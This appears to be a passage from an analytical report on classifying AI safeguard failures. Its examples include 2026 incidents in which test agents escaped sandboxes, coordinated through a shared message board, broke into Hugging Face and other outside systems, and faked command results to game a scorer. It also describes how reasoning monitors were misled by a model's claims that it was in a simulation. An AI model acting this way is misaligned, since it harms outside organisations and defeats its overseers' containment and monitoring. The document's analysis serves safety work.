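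An analyst can deal with this by recording whose standard the rule failed. OpenAI's referral threshold failed the company's own later criteria, and Meta's passage failed the policy its spokesman cited. Both standards are firmer grounds than the analyst's opinion. The record should also state whether anyone with authority knew what the rule allowed and accepted it, or that this is unknown, as it still is for the passage in Meta's document.

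### What companies blame and what they change

A company chooses which explanation of a failure to publish. Blaming a bypass is one comfortable choice, and calling the safeguard "miscalibrated" can be another, because it can make a decision sound like a technical setting. If the company says the safeguard was missing, people may ask why it launched without one. Readers can partly check the explanation against the repair, since a company that wants to stop the harm has to change whatever caused it.

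| Case | What the company blamed | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's sycophancy | Gaps in its tests and its own launch decision | Added tests; made behaviour problems grounds for blocking a launch |
| ChatGPT and users in distress | Safety training that degrades in long chats; underrated severity | Adjusted thresholds, retrained the model, added summaries across chats |
| Meta's chatbot rules | Erroneous passages in a document | Deleted the passages; later announced parental controls and suspended teenagers' access |
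| Referral to the police | Conversations that did not meet the threshold | Loosened the criteria; promised better detection of banned users |
| Grok's instructions | An unauthorised change that avoided review | Promised extra checks on employees; published the prompts |
| Grok's images | User requests and "adversarial hacking" | Blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing |

The company's explanation and its fix differ most for Grok's images. If hacking had been the main cause, X would have needed to recognise disguised requests, but it blocked a whole class of plain ones. Meta also did more than its explanation required. If a few erroneous passages had been the only problem, deleting them would have been enough, but Meta also announced controls that its staff had requested in 2024.

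Repairs are also imperfect evidence, because a company may add a protection when a court case is approaching or customers are angry, without believing that its absence caused the harm. American courts generally do not let a plaintiff use later repairs to prove that a company was at fault, partly because allowing this would discourage companies from making repairs. An analyst can still consider repairs, but should treat them as a clue rather than an admission of fault.

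Some companies publish explanations that reflect badly on themselves. The software developer Simon Willison criticised OpenAI's first post about sycophancy as "relatively thin", but Willison (2025) compared the second to "a good outage postmortem". In the second post, OpenAI admitted that a test was missing, that staff had noticed something wrong and that managers had made the wrong decision. It may have been easier to be candid about a fault that OpenAI had reversed within days than about a death that was the subject of a lawsuit.

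The companies' opponents also choose explanations that suit them. New Mexico's attorney general needed to show that Meta had rejected reasonable protections, and a law firm that sues technology companies benefits if a failure looks deliberate. The most useful evidence is in documents that people wrote before they knew there would be a dispute, such as test results, drafts of a policy and messages objecting to it. The public first saw Meta's messages about parental controls five months after the company had called its rules an error, and only because a state had sued.

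## Company accounts of AI agents that reached outside systems

In the second half of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. Their accounts describe the safeguards in more detail than most accounts of chatbot failures do, but the incidents are harder to sort because each involved many safeguards in different states. The agent was also both the danger the safeguards had to contain and, because it was trained to be cautious, one of the safeguards.

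### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program to obtain a hidden answer. The agents worked in sandboxes, without internet access or permission to contact one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises what followed, and OpenAI's longer technical report adds detail about the warnings that came first:

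- Late May: an internal team noticed an agent using a shared internal service as a message board, and saw instances of forbidden internet access.
- 27 June: a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- 5 July: after the shared service crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.
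- 8 and 9 July: agents got back onto the internet, set up a new message board and broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service.
- 11 to 13 July: agents broke into Hugging Face, ran commands on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The next day OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
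- 19 July: another alert led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it connected its own agents to the intrusion.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

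The agents were trying to cheat on the test. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Most agents had already worked out the hidden answer illegitimately, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to check how they got it. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack did not improve their scores.

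### The state of each safeguard

The table applies the definitions to each safeguard as it stood in July. OpenAI did not use these labels.

| Safeguard | State | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity | Missing, by decision | OpenAI turned them off to measure the models' full ability |
| Production instructions and automatic review of risky actions | Missing | OpenAI had not extended them to these tests |
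| Monitoring of the models' written reasoning | Missing | It ran on many training runs and most internal coding, but not here |
| Network isolation | Bypassed | Agents exploited previously unknown software flaws |
| Separation of agents from one another | Missing | Nothing stopped them leaving messages in a service they all used |
| The rule to use only the specified flaw | Bypassed | Agents read the rule and looked for ways round it |
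| Security alerts | Worked | Tools raised alarms on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July |
| Human response to warnings | Varied | See below |

Network isolation is the clearest bypass in the table. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent when it tried to reach the internet in the ordinary way, and the agent then found a route that avoided them. The blocked attempt shows that the safeguard applied on the ordinary route, which is usually the hardest thing for an outsider to establish.

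The separation of agents is a less obvious case of a missing safeguard. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and did not enable communication between them, but it built nothing to enforce this, much as Replit's code freeze relied on the agent to comply. OpenAI's summary describes the agents' message board as unauthorised, which suggests a bypass. However, OpenAI had given them access to the shared service, and in May they could leave messages there without exploiting any flaw.

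### Safeguards that OpenAI had turned off

OpenAI had the authority to switch off its classifiers, so they count as missing under the definitions, although that label doesn't show that OpenAI switched them off deliberately. A classifier that blocks attacks on software would make a test of attacking software useless. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's test was "totally normal" and that people had run such tests for years.

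The Management Oversight and Risk Tree's "assumed risk" is a better description if OpenAI analysed the danger first. In that analysis, OpenAI presumably concluded that the models might do dangerous things, but only inside a sandbox it had tested. That was reasonable as long as the sandbox contained them. By 5 July responders knew that agents had taken administrator control of a service connected to the sandbox, and OpenAI resumed the tests two days later with the known routes closed. Nothing in its account indicates that anyone reconsidered running without classifiers. A record of a deliberately disabled safeguard should include the other safeguard that the decision relied on, because the decision needs to be reconsidered whenever that other safeguard fails.

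The same defence does not apply to the missing monitor. Chain-of-thought monitoring checks the reasoning a model writes as it works and alerts staff. It doesn't stop the model from attacking anything, so running it would not have lowered the models' scores. OpenAI already used it for most of its internal coding agents. Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told Scientific American he was surprised that OpenAI had not already been monitoring whole runs. He was speaking after the event, but OpenAI's use of monitoring elsewhere is an independent reason to expect it here, so this safeguard can be classed simply as missing.

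OpenAI also built a new evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. In experiments that the technical report calls preliminary, OpenAI found that this tendency "can drop over 100x" when a model has the instructions and surrounding software used in production for customers, rather than the lighter, generic instructions that OpenAI gives to research models.

When many agents are running, making each one 100 times less likely to break out can reduce the chance of an incident by much less than 100-fold. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If it launched 20,000 and each independently had a 1 in 100 chance of breaking out, about 200 would do so. Cutting that chance to 1 in 10,000 would reduce the expected number to two, but the probability of at least one breaking out would still be 86 per cent. One may be enough to cause an incident, because the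 July agents posted their discoveries where others could use them. The production setup would probably have made the attack much smaller and might have kept the message board from attracting many agents, but the 100-fold figure does not show that it would have prevented the intrusion.

### Three warnings

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) provides the strongest case for a fourth category, which could be called "ignored". If a monitor raises a correct alert and people ignore it, the monitor is not missing, bypassed or miscalibrated.

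The three warnings differ too much for that label to be useful. In late May, people noticed the message board, but the leaders who handled the July alert never learned the significance of what they had seen. That suggests a rule for passing on such observations was missing or too vague to apply. On 27 June, by contrast, the responders knew that agents from an ExploitGym run were using the shared service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The staff on call still judged that the run could continue. If they understood the situation correctly, their judgement was a miscalibrated safeguard, because they examined the case and reached the wrong verdict.

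After the warning of 5 July, responders took the service offline, revoked credentials, closed the routes they had found and reported a flaw to the software's developer. But according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge did not realize that agents were coordinating, although colleagues had noticed the message board in May and again in June. The leaders acted sensibly on an incomplete description, so this case is closest to a breakdown, like the outdated drawings in the cable accident.

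If the response to each warning gets its own label, no fourth category is necessary, but an analyst has to know what the responders knew and why they acted as they did. OpenAI has not published the reasoning of the staff who let the run continue on 27 June. They may have been following a policy that tolerated this sort of activity inside a sandbox. If so, they correctly applied a miscalibrated policy.

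OpenAI reports that its new monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had by then used its knowledge of the incident to make its reviews better at catching this kind of behaviour, so the comparison favours the new system. More importantly, the company did get an alert two weeks before the break-in and carried on, so an alert from the new system would have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

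### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's plan has four parts, and each corresponds fairly well to one of the failures.

| Part of the plan | Main changes | State it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Security and containment | Stronger sandboxes, two independent layers of network isolation, restricted shared services, regular attacks by OpenAI's own models | Bypassed isolation; missing separation of agents |
| Monitoring | Reasoning monitors on all tool-using training and tests of models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or more so | Missing monitor |
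| Alignment | Training that rewards models for stopping when a task is broken and for distrusting unauthorised instructions | The models' own conduct |
| Incident response | Rules on what to escalate, who must respond and who may stop a run | Missing escalation rule; miscalibrated response |

Under a small change to monitoring and response, responders to the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default followed on 27 June, when the run continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. The new rule also means more interrupted research.

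OpenAI is responding to the disabled classifiers mostly by improving containment, because tests of a model's full ability still have to run without classifiers. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on the latest models it meant to release. In late August, its largest planned run was still on hold.

In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described moving research models into offline environments behind several layers of isolation, then having its strongest models attack those layers. The attacking models still found new ways to reach the internet and to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. The exercise was meant to find such weaknesses, but it also shows that a repaired sandbox can still have others that nobody has found.

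EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports a real case from a few weeks earlier. OpenAI's monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Isolation failed in both July and September, but in September a monitor was in place and the people who received its alert stopped the work.

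OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, extends the same approach to models that staff and customers use. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal use involving tools, and that a model reaching the internet during research triggers an automatic pause. A system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. If Control Room becomes unavailable, output from the most capable research models also stops, so a technical fault causes a delay instead of removing the protection.

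### What outsiders could check

Most of the labels above depend on OpenAI's own account. Wijk and colleagues agreed to answer seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why. They did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's investigation, its planned repairs or the warnings in May. Their review period began on 26 June, but nearly all the data they reviewed came from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their text, although they report that the document discloses any important removal.

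Within those limits, the researchers had good access. OpenAI extended a planned two-day visit to six days, and they received about 1,300 transcripts with the models' reasoning intact. METR took no payment. Because there was far too much material to read, the researchers delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They warn that they could not rule out errors or deliberate distortion in its summaries.

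The two accounts mostly agree where they overlap, but some of their differences matter for classification. OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as an attempt to steal answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand and deceive the scorer, and OpenAI's shorter summary partly agrees. This difference affects what a monitor should look for, because an agent trying to deceive a scorer may also falsify the evidence a monitor reads.

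Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked the recorded results of some commands in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those they examined for this. All the examples they detected were small trials aimed at the automated scorer, not at people. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both findings could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different record from the transcripts it supplied. If the monitors use those same transcripts, an agent could have bypassed the new monitoring with techniques that already existed in July.

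Critics thought the inquiry was too narrow. One reader of the version on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI for setting "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash, required by law if companies would not grant it. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, another LessWrong post, criticized the technical report for including almost none of the models' reasoning and none of the employees'. The criticism about the models is a little unfair, because OpenAI's summary quotes them at length, but the one about the employees is strong, because an analyst needs their reasoning to label the response of 27 June.

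California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of endangering computer systems and stonewalling state investigations. Katz's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI's agents escaped more than 80 times. According to the complaint, as reported in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), that number came from OpenAI, which told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents "over 80 times" during testing.

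OpenAI begins its account by describing models that "circumvented" controls, while the state alleges that the company tested them without the safeguards and monitoring that the public needed. Both descriptions fit part of the table above. If the figure of 80 is right, OpenAI's files contain a better sample than any public database for measuring how often safeguards are missing, bypassed or miscalibrated, and the lawsuit may make some of it public.

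### Anthropic's four intrusions

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted other developers to search their own records. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) argues that the resulting disclosures describe different failures. OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw. Misconfigurations had left models from Anthropic and Meta connected to the live internet. At Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, the list of permitted destinations was too broad. EDRM was not using this report's scheme, but its three descriptions correspond almost exactly to a bypassed, a missing and a miscalibrated safeguard against the same harm.

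Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed intrusions into three organisations' systems. The tests ran in an environment built by an outside partner. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner had left the environment connected to the internet. Claude had been told that it had no internet access. The cyber safeguards were off for the test, as they were at OpenAI.

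Network isolation counts as missing here, since no one had to bypass it. But this case differs from one in which no one thought of isolation. Anthropic expected it, the prompts described it, and each organisation may have believed that the other had provided it. The remedy was partly organisational, and Anthropic now sets requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

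In its assessment of 9 September, Anthropic reported a fourth intrusion, from January, that its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation, in which it had called the incidents closer to operational failures because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. It now concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and had shown what it calls biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing.

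The retraction does not change the state of the isolation, but it raises a question about another safeguard, the model's own caution. If Claude had a false description of its surroundings, the incident did not fairly test its caution. If it had enough evidence of its true surroundings and went ahead anyway, its caution was miscalibrated. Anthropic could investigate this by editing the evidence in the transcript and rerunning the model from that point, a method called resampling. This is similar to testing a filter by sending it the plain version of a disguised request.

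| Model | What it did | State of its own caution |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Miscalibrated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target, and deleted records | Miscalibrated, with no written limits to guide it |
| An internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped on realising they were real | Worked, late and probably by luck |
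| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Unknown |

Mythos 5 is the most worrying case. Clearer signs that its surroundings were real had little effect on its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model individual results from the incident without the preceding context, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. A false belief that it was in a simulation therefore explains less of the model's behaviour than its written reasoning implied.

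Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. None of the prompts had specified which systems the model could target. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. One missing safeguard was a written scope, which human security testers normally have. It would probably have helped in this case, but might have done less to restrain Mythos 5.

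Labelling a safeguard from a single event can be misleading. The internal research model eventually stopped attacking, once it concluded that the target was real, but in most of Anthropic's reruns it continued. A reader with only the original log would classify the model's caution as a working safeguard, even though it usually failed in the reruns.

Anthropic also checked which of its monitors would have caught the three main incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught this kind of behaviour reliably. The classifiers on a later model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents, and the classifiers that review risky actions in Anthropic's coding products would have blocked two. New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation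 led the monitor to classify the incident as harming no one.

That miss is hard to classify. Mythos 5 supplied a false description, which points to a bypass, but Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight in any of these incidents. Miscalibration seems the better label, because the monitor also had a record of the model's actions and appears to have given too much weight to the model's explanation. Running the monitor again without the model's reasoning would help settle this. The miss also weakens the case for relying mainly on such monitors, as parts of OpenAI's plan do. OpenAI's agents were easy to catch because they wrote openly about cheating, but a monitor has much less to find when a model has convinced itself of an innocent explanation.

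Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a related case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test. The model took a series of unauthorised actions on live sites, including GitHub. The model, the missing cyber safeguards and the type of harm were much the same as in Anthropic's own tests. But isolation should not be classed as "missing" in both cases, because its absence was a design decision in the Institute's test and the result of a misunderstanding in Anthropic's.

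Anthropic gave METR broader terms for its inquiry than OpenAI did. The agreement runs for at least eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the incident period and lets employees share confidential information.

### Claude's unintended actions on ordinary websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, reports that Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data for which a site required a token or payment, and bypassed limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier intrusions.

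In the last two kinds of case, Claude bypassed safeguards that belonged to different organisations. Anthropic had set the limits on the fetching tool, while the website had restricted access to the data. An organisation whose paywall is bypassed in this way can strengthen it but cannot retrain Claude, and it may never have agreed to take part in a test.

The form is different because public forms are meant to be submitted, so the website's owner had no reason to block it. An approval step on Anthropic's side, or better judgement by Claude about which forms have consequences, might have prevented the mistake. Anthropic gives too few details to tell whether any approval step was in place. It withheld them to protect the organisations involved, some of which had asked it to, so several of these safeguards can only be recorded as "unknown".

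Anthropic's remedy did not depend on any of those labels. The company cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). An agent with no connection cannot submit a form, whether the missing protection was an approval step or the model's own restraint. The measure does not help with tasks that require the web, and Anthropic's report covers its staff's use of Claude as well as the evaluations.

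### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI

Smaller organisations have had similar incidents. In October 2026, Trajectory Labs, a company that evaluates AI models, ran a test in which agents tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in which agents probed the site and impersonated staff. The agents obtained no private data, so these were near misses. Both organisations published accounts on 13 November.

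According to *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026), Trajectory had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents went looking for answers that did not exist. Trajectory then redirected them to a local copy of Epoch's site, but they worked out that it was a copy and returned to the real one. This happened twice. A manager's medical leave also left a gap in supervision.

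At first, isolation from the live site was missing. The local copy then served as a safeguard, which the agents bypassed when they first returned to the live site. By the second return, Trajectory knew that a copy would not contain them, and the test still lacked a block on the live site, so "missing" is again the more useful label. Human supervision is harder to label. If the manager was responsible for watching the agents, supervision broke down, and if nobody had arranged a replacement, a plan for absences was missing.

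Epoch has proposed three minimum standards for such tests: informed consent, active monitoring and full reporting. Consent is the most interesting for classification because it would give the outside organisation a safeguard of its own. If asked, Epoch could have refused the test or prepared for it. Neely admires the candour of both reports but concedes that two voluntary accounts provide little basis for conclusions, since each organisation had a reputation to protect and knew that the other would publish.

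### The model's own conduct

A barrier investigator would treat these models as the source of danger and everything around them as barriers. The caution that developers train into a model can also count as a barrier, because the Management Oversight and Risk Tree includes barriers on the source itself. The scheme can then label much of what the OpenAI agents did. One agent's caution was miscalibrated, because it wrote that attacking a third party was "arguably unauthorized" and continued. Caution worked in other agents, which read the message board, called the activity unethical and declined to join.

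An agent bypassed the caution of at least one other agent, which had paused over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. The second agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation. The second agent had no authority to give this instruction, but it had the same effect as a false claim by a human user. Some 1,200 agents were on the board, so no single description of the model's caution fits the whole incident, although most agents behaved alike. Of the 533 active there during the main attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in.

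The labels are less useful for explaining why the agents were so determined to cheat. OpenAI reviewed its records and found that attempts to probe systems beyond the task had increased during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that some of these attempts had earned rewards. This problem fits more naturally under Ezell and colleagues' system factors, which include the learning method. The reward system could be called a miscalibrated safeguard because it rewarded cheating, but its main purpose was to make the model capable, and if the term were used this broadly, every flaw in training would count as a safeguard failure.

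Such events can also be sorted by what the AI system did. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from IST, a security research institute in the United States, assigns incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute to Level 2 of its scale for loss of control. That level includes cases where isolation was bypassed, cases where it was missing and cases where it was never intended. A government can use the scale to judge how alarmed to be, while an engineer can use the safeguard labels to decide which protection to examine. Neither method shows that agents at several of these organisations had been given tasks they could not complete by permitted means.

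That pattern is visible only in the descriptions of the tests. Examples are OpenAI's 198 unsolved tasks, the early Opus 4.6 that could not abort its exercise, and Trajectory's order never to give up. In response, OpenAI now rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping, and Anthropic has added a test in which the exercise is misconfigured and has no permitted solution. In that kind of simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic cautions that the newer models took such actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true here.

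## Whether each category needs a different remedy

Classifying a safeguard failure is useful mainly if it helps someone choose a repair. The obvious rule is to add missing safeguards, strengthen bypassed ones, and correct the criteria of miscalibrated ones. Many repairs that companies made after chatbot and agent failures fit this rule reasonably well. But no published study appears to have tested it on AI incidents, and evidence from hospitals suggests that how a repair works may matter as much as the kind of failure it addresses.

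### How a wrong label leads to a wrong repair

Imagine an online shop whose AI agent handles refunds. A clerk must approve any card refund above £100, but dishonest customers are still getting £300 each. The agent may be paying them in store credit, which nobody has to approve. Customers may be asking for four refunds of £75 to stay under the limit. Or the clerk may be approving the full £300, because the shop's rules accept any claim that a parcel never arrived.

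| What went wrong | Add a safeguard | Strengthen the existing one | Correct its criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing: nobody checks store credit | **Approval for store credit stops the loss** | Tighter control of card refunds doesn't affect store credit | A lower limit on card refunds doesn't affect it either |
| Bypassed: customers split the refund | A second clerk for refunds above £100 never receives the requests | **Adding up each customer's refunds stops the loss** | With a limit of £50, customers ask for six refunds of £50 |
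| Miscalibrated: the clerk follows a bad rule | A second clerk follows the same rule | Nobody can avoid the clerk, who still approves the refund | **Checking the courier's records stops the loss** |

Lowering the refund limit also sends many honest customers to the clerk. A text filter with a stricter threshold likewise refuses more harmless messages, and people who disguise harmful ones can adapt to the new threshold.

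The repairs overlap a little, as the categories do. Adding up a customer's refunds strengthens the limit by closing a way around it, but it could also count as a better criterion. The shop doesn't need to decide which it is, as long as it tests the repair on split refunds.

### CSET's six mechanisms of harm

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) divides the causes of AI incidents into six "mechanisms" and argues that incidents with different causes need different prevention. Hoffmann works at CSET, the Georgetown research group behind one of the AI Incident Database's taxonomies.

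| Mechanism | How the harm arises | Prevention that Hoffmann suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds a system for a harmful purpose | Bans, or strict rules and accountability where society accepts the purpose, as in defence |
| AI misuse | A user turns a system to harm against the developer's intentions | Controls on outputs, restricted release, testing for misuse |
| Attacks on AI systems | An attacker makes a system misbehave | Redundancy, on the assumption that attackers will compromise some parts |
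| AI failures | A system makes errors, malfunctions or produces biased results | Testing, standards, and ways to challenge decisions |
| Failures of human oversight | A person does not catch or overrule a bad output | Interfaces and working conditions that suit human limits |
| Integration harm | A working system does damage in the setting where people use it | Impact assessments before deployment |

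Hoffmann derived the mechanisms from more than 200 incidents that CSET had annotated, by looking for patterns in the events between an AI system's deployment and the harm. Those incidents were not a random sample, so Hoffmann also applied the mechanisms to 200 incidents drawn at random from the database. AI failures contributed to 89 of them, and some incidents involved several mechanisms. In 48 cases, Hoffmann could not tell whether the harm was by design or from misuse, usually because outsiders did not know which model was involved.

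This second stage tested whether the mechanisms fit new incidents, but not whether the suggested prevention works. Hoffmann supports the suggestions with argument and other people's research, some of which is discouraging. For example, explaining an AI system's output to the person supervising it is a popular way to reduce blind trust, but in some experiments explanations increased it.

The mechanisms also don't replace the three categories. Misuse, for example, describes what the user wanted, so an engineer still has to find out whether the safeguard was missing, bypassed or miscalibrated before fixing the problem.

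One of Hoffmann's cases shows how adding a safeguard can fail. ETS, which ran an English test for people seeking British visas, used voice recognition to look for candidates who had sent someone else to take the test. The software flagged 97 per cent of recordings over three years. Two staff had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid, yet they did so for more than half of the flagged tests. The British government therefore cancelled visas. Hoffmann thinks the reviewers probably trusted the software too much and let its result influence their own judgement. A third reviewer with the same bias would have added little. Counting the flagged recordings would have shown that something was wrong, since it is hard to believe that almost every candidate cheated.

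A new safeguard can also weaken another one. In 2016, Chicago's police began using ShotSpotter, which detects gunfire by sound. According to an evaluation that Hoffmann cites, ShotSpotter led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before, and officers took longer to reach people who had called 911.

### A taxonomy of what organisations did

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, started from the responses to incidents instead of the causes. They collected 9,705 news articles from three incident databases and used the language model GPT-5-mini to extract any action taken in response. It found actions in 6,893 articles. They then sorted the actions using an existing MIT taxonomy, which other researchers had built from 831 measures recommended in 13 frameworks, and added categories for responses it did not cover.

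The new categories include withdrawing a product, legal action, financial penalties, and "avoidance and denial", in which a company rejects responsibility without changing anything. Denial counts because the taxonomy records what organisations did, whether or not it could have reduced the harm. The researchers checked 300 classified texts by hand and found that different prompts changed each category's share of the labels by only 1 to 3 per cent. That shows the model was consistent, but it could still have made the same mistakes with each prompt.

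Despite the paper's title, the researchers did not measure which remedies worked. They write that their taxonomy maps failures to remedies, but they classify only the remedies in their tables, and they call the result "primarily descriptive and evaluative". One of their examples shows that a response may not solve the problem. From an article about disturbing videos on YouTube Kids, the model extracted nine items, including an apology, the removal of more than 50 channels and tighter rule enforcement. According to the article's headline, the app was still showing such videos.

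Lawyers' use of invented citations is another example. The missing safeguard was a check of each citation against a legal database. Popchanovska and colleagues list penalties of $5,000 in New York, $2,000 and a compulsory course on AI in Texas, a $1,000 donation in Utah and $31,000 in California. These penalties may encourage lawyers to check citations, but lawyers can still skip the check. The repeated cases do not prove that fines had no effect, because lawyers were probably also using chatbots more.

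### The hierarchy of corrective actions in hospitals

Hospitals have much more experience choosing repairs after an incident. Many respond to a serious event with a root cause analysis, in which a small team reconstructs what happened, identifies the contributing factors and recommends changes. *RCA2*, a guide from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), ranks those changes in an "action hierarchy" that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) developed in 2001. An action ranks higher the less it relies on people remembering to do something. The last column below extends the idea to AI.

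| Strength | Hospital examples | Possible AI equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Tubes that fit only the correct connector; a simpler process; standard equipment | Giving an agent no credentials for live data |
| Intermediate | Two nurses calculating a dose independently; software alerts; checklists | Two monitors that judge an action without sharing their conclusions |
| Weaker | One nurse checking another's calculation; warnings; new policies; training | An instruction telling the agent to be careful |

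The ranking applies equally to all three categories, so knowing an incident's category helps identify what to repair but not how dependable the repair will be. A company that finds a missing safeguard can write a new policy, which is a weak repair, or build a technical block, which is a strong one. Both follow the advice to "add what was missing". After a bypass, the weaker repair is to remind people of the rule, and the stronger one is to close the route they used. For a miscalibrated safeguard, the weaker repair is to ask reviewers to use better judgement, and the stronger one is to rewrite the criteria they apply.

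The hierarchy also distinguishes independent checks from reviews of finished work. Two nurses who each calculate a dose separately are unlikely to make the same mistake, but a nurse who reviews a colleague's finished calculation may follow the same wrong step. An AI monitor that reads an agent's explanation before judging its actions could likewise follow the agent's faulty reasoning.

The three remedies leave out the important option of removing the danger so that no safeguard is needed. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes this as the most effective kind of change, ahead of guarding against a hazard or warning people about it. Cutting an agent's internet access, as Anthropic did for its internal evaluations, comes close to removing the danger.

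### What hospitals chose, and whether events recurred

Kellogg and colleagues read 302 root cause analyses conducted at one American hospital between 2001 and 2008. Of the solutions the analysis teams proposed, 20 per cent were training, 19.6 per cent were process changes and 15.2 per cent were reinforcement of an existing policy. Surgeons continued to leave objects inside patients throughout the period, although the hospital analysed each case.

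After one such event, the team blamed human error, concluded that the hospital's sponge-counting policy was effective as written, and proposed re-emphasising it at staff meetings. A reminder would make sense if staff had skipped the count. If they had counted carefully and still got the wrong total, the method was unreliable and a reminder would not fix it. Watching some ordinary operations might have shown which had happened.

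In another case the count was wrong and staff ordered an X-ray, but nobody spotted the sponge because the image did not cover the whole abdomen. More training in reading X-rays would not have fixed that. The team proposed that the surgeon and radiologist agree on the area to image, which addresses the cause. These two cases support finding out why a safeguard failed before repairing it, although the study doesn't record whether either repair worked.

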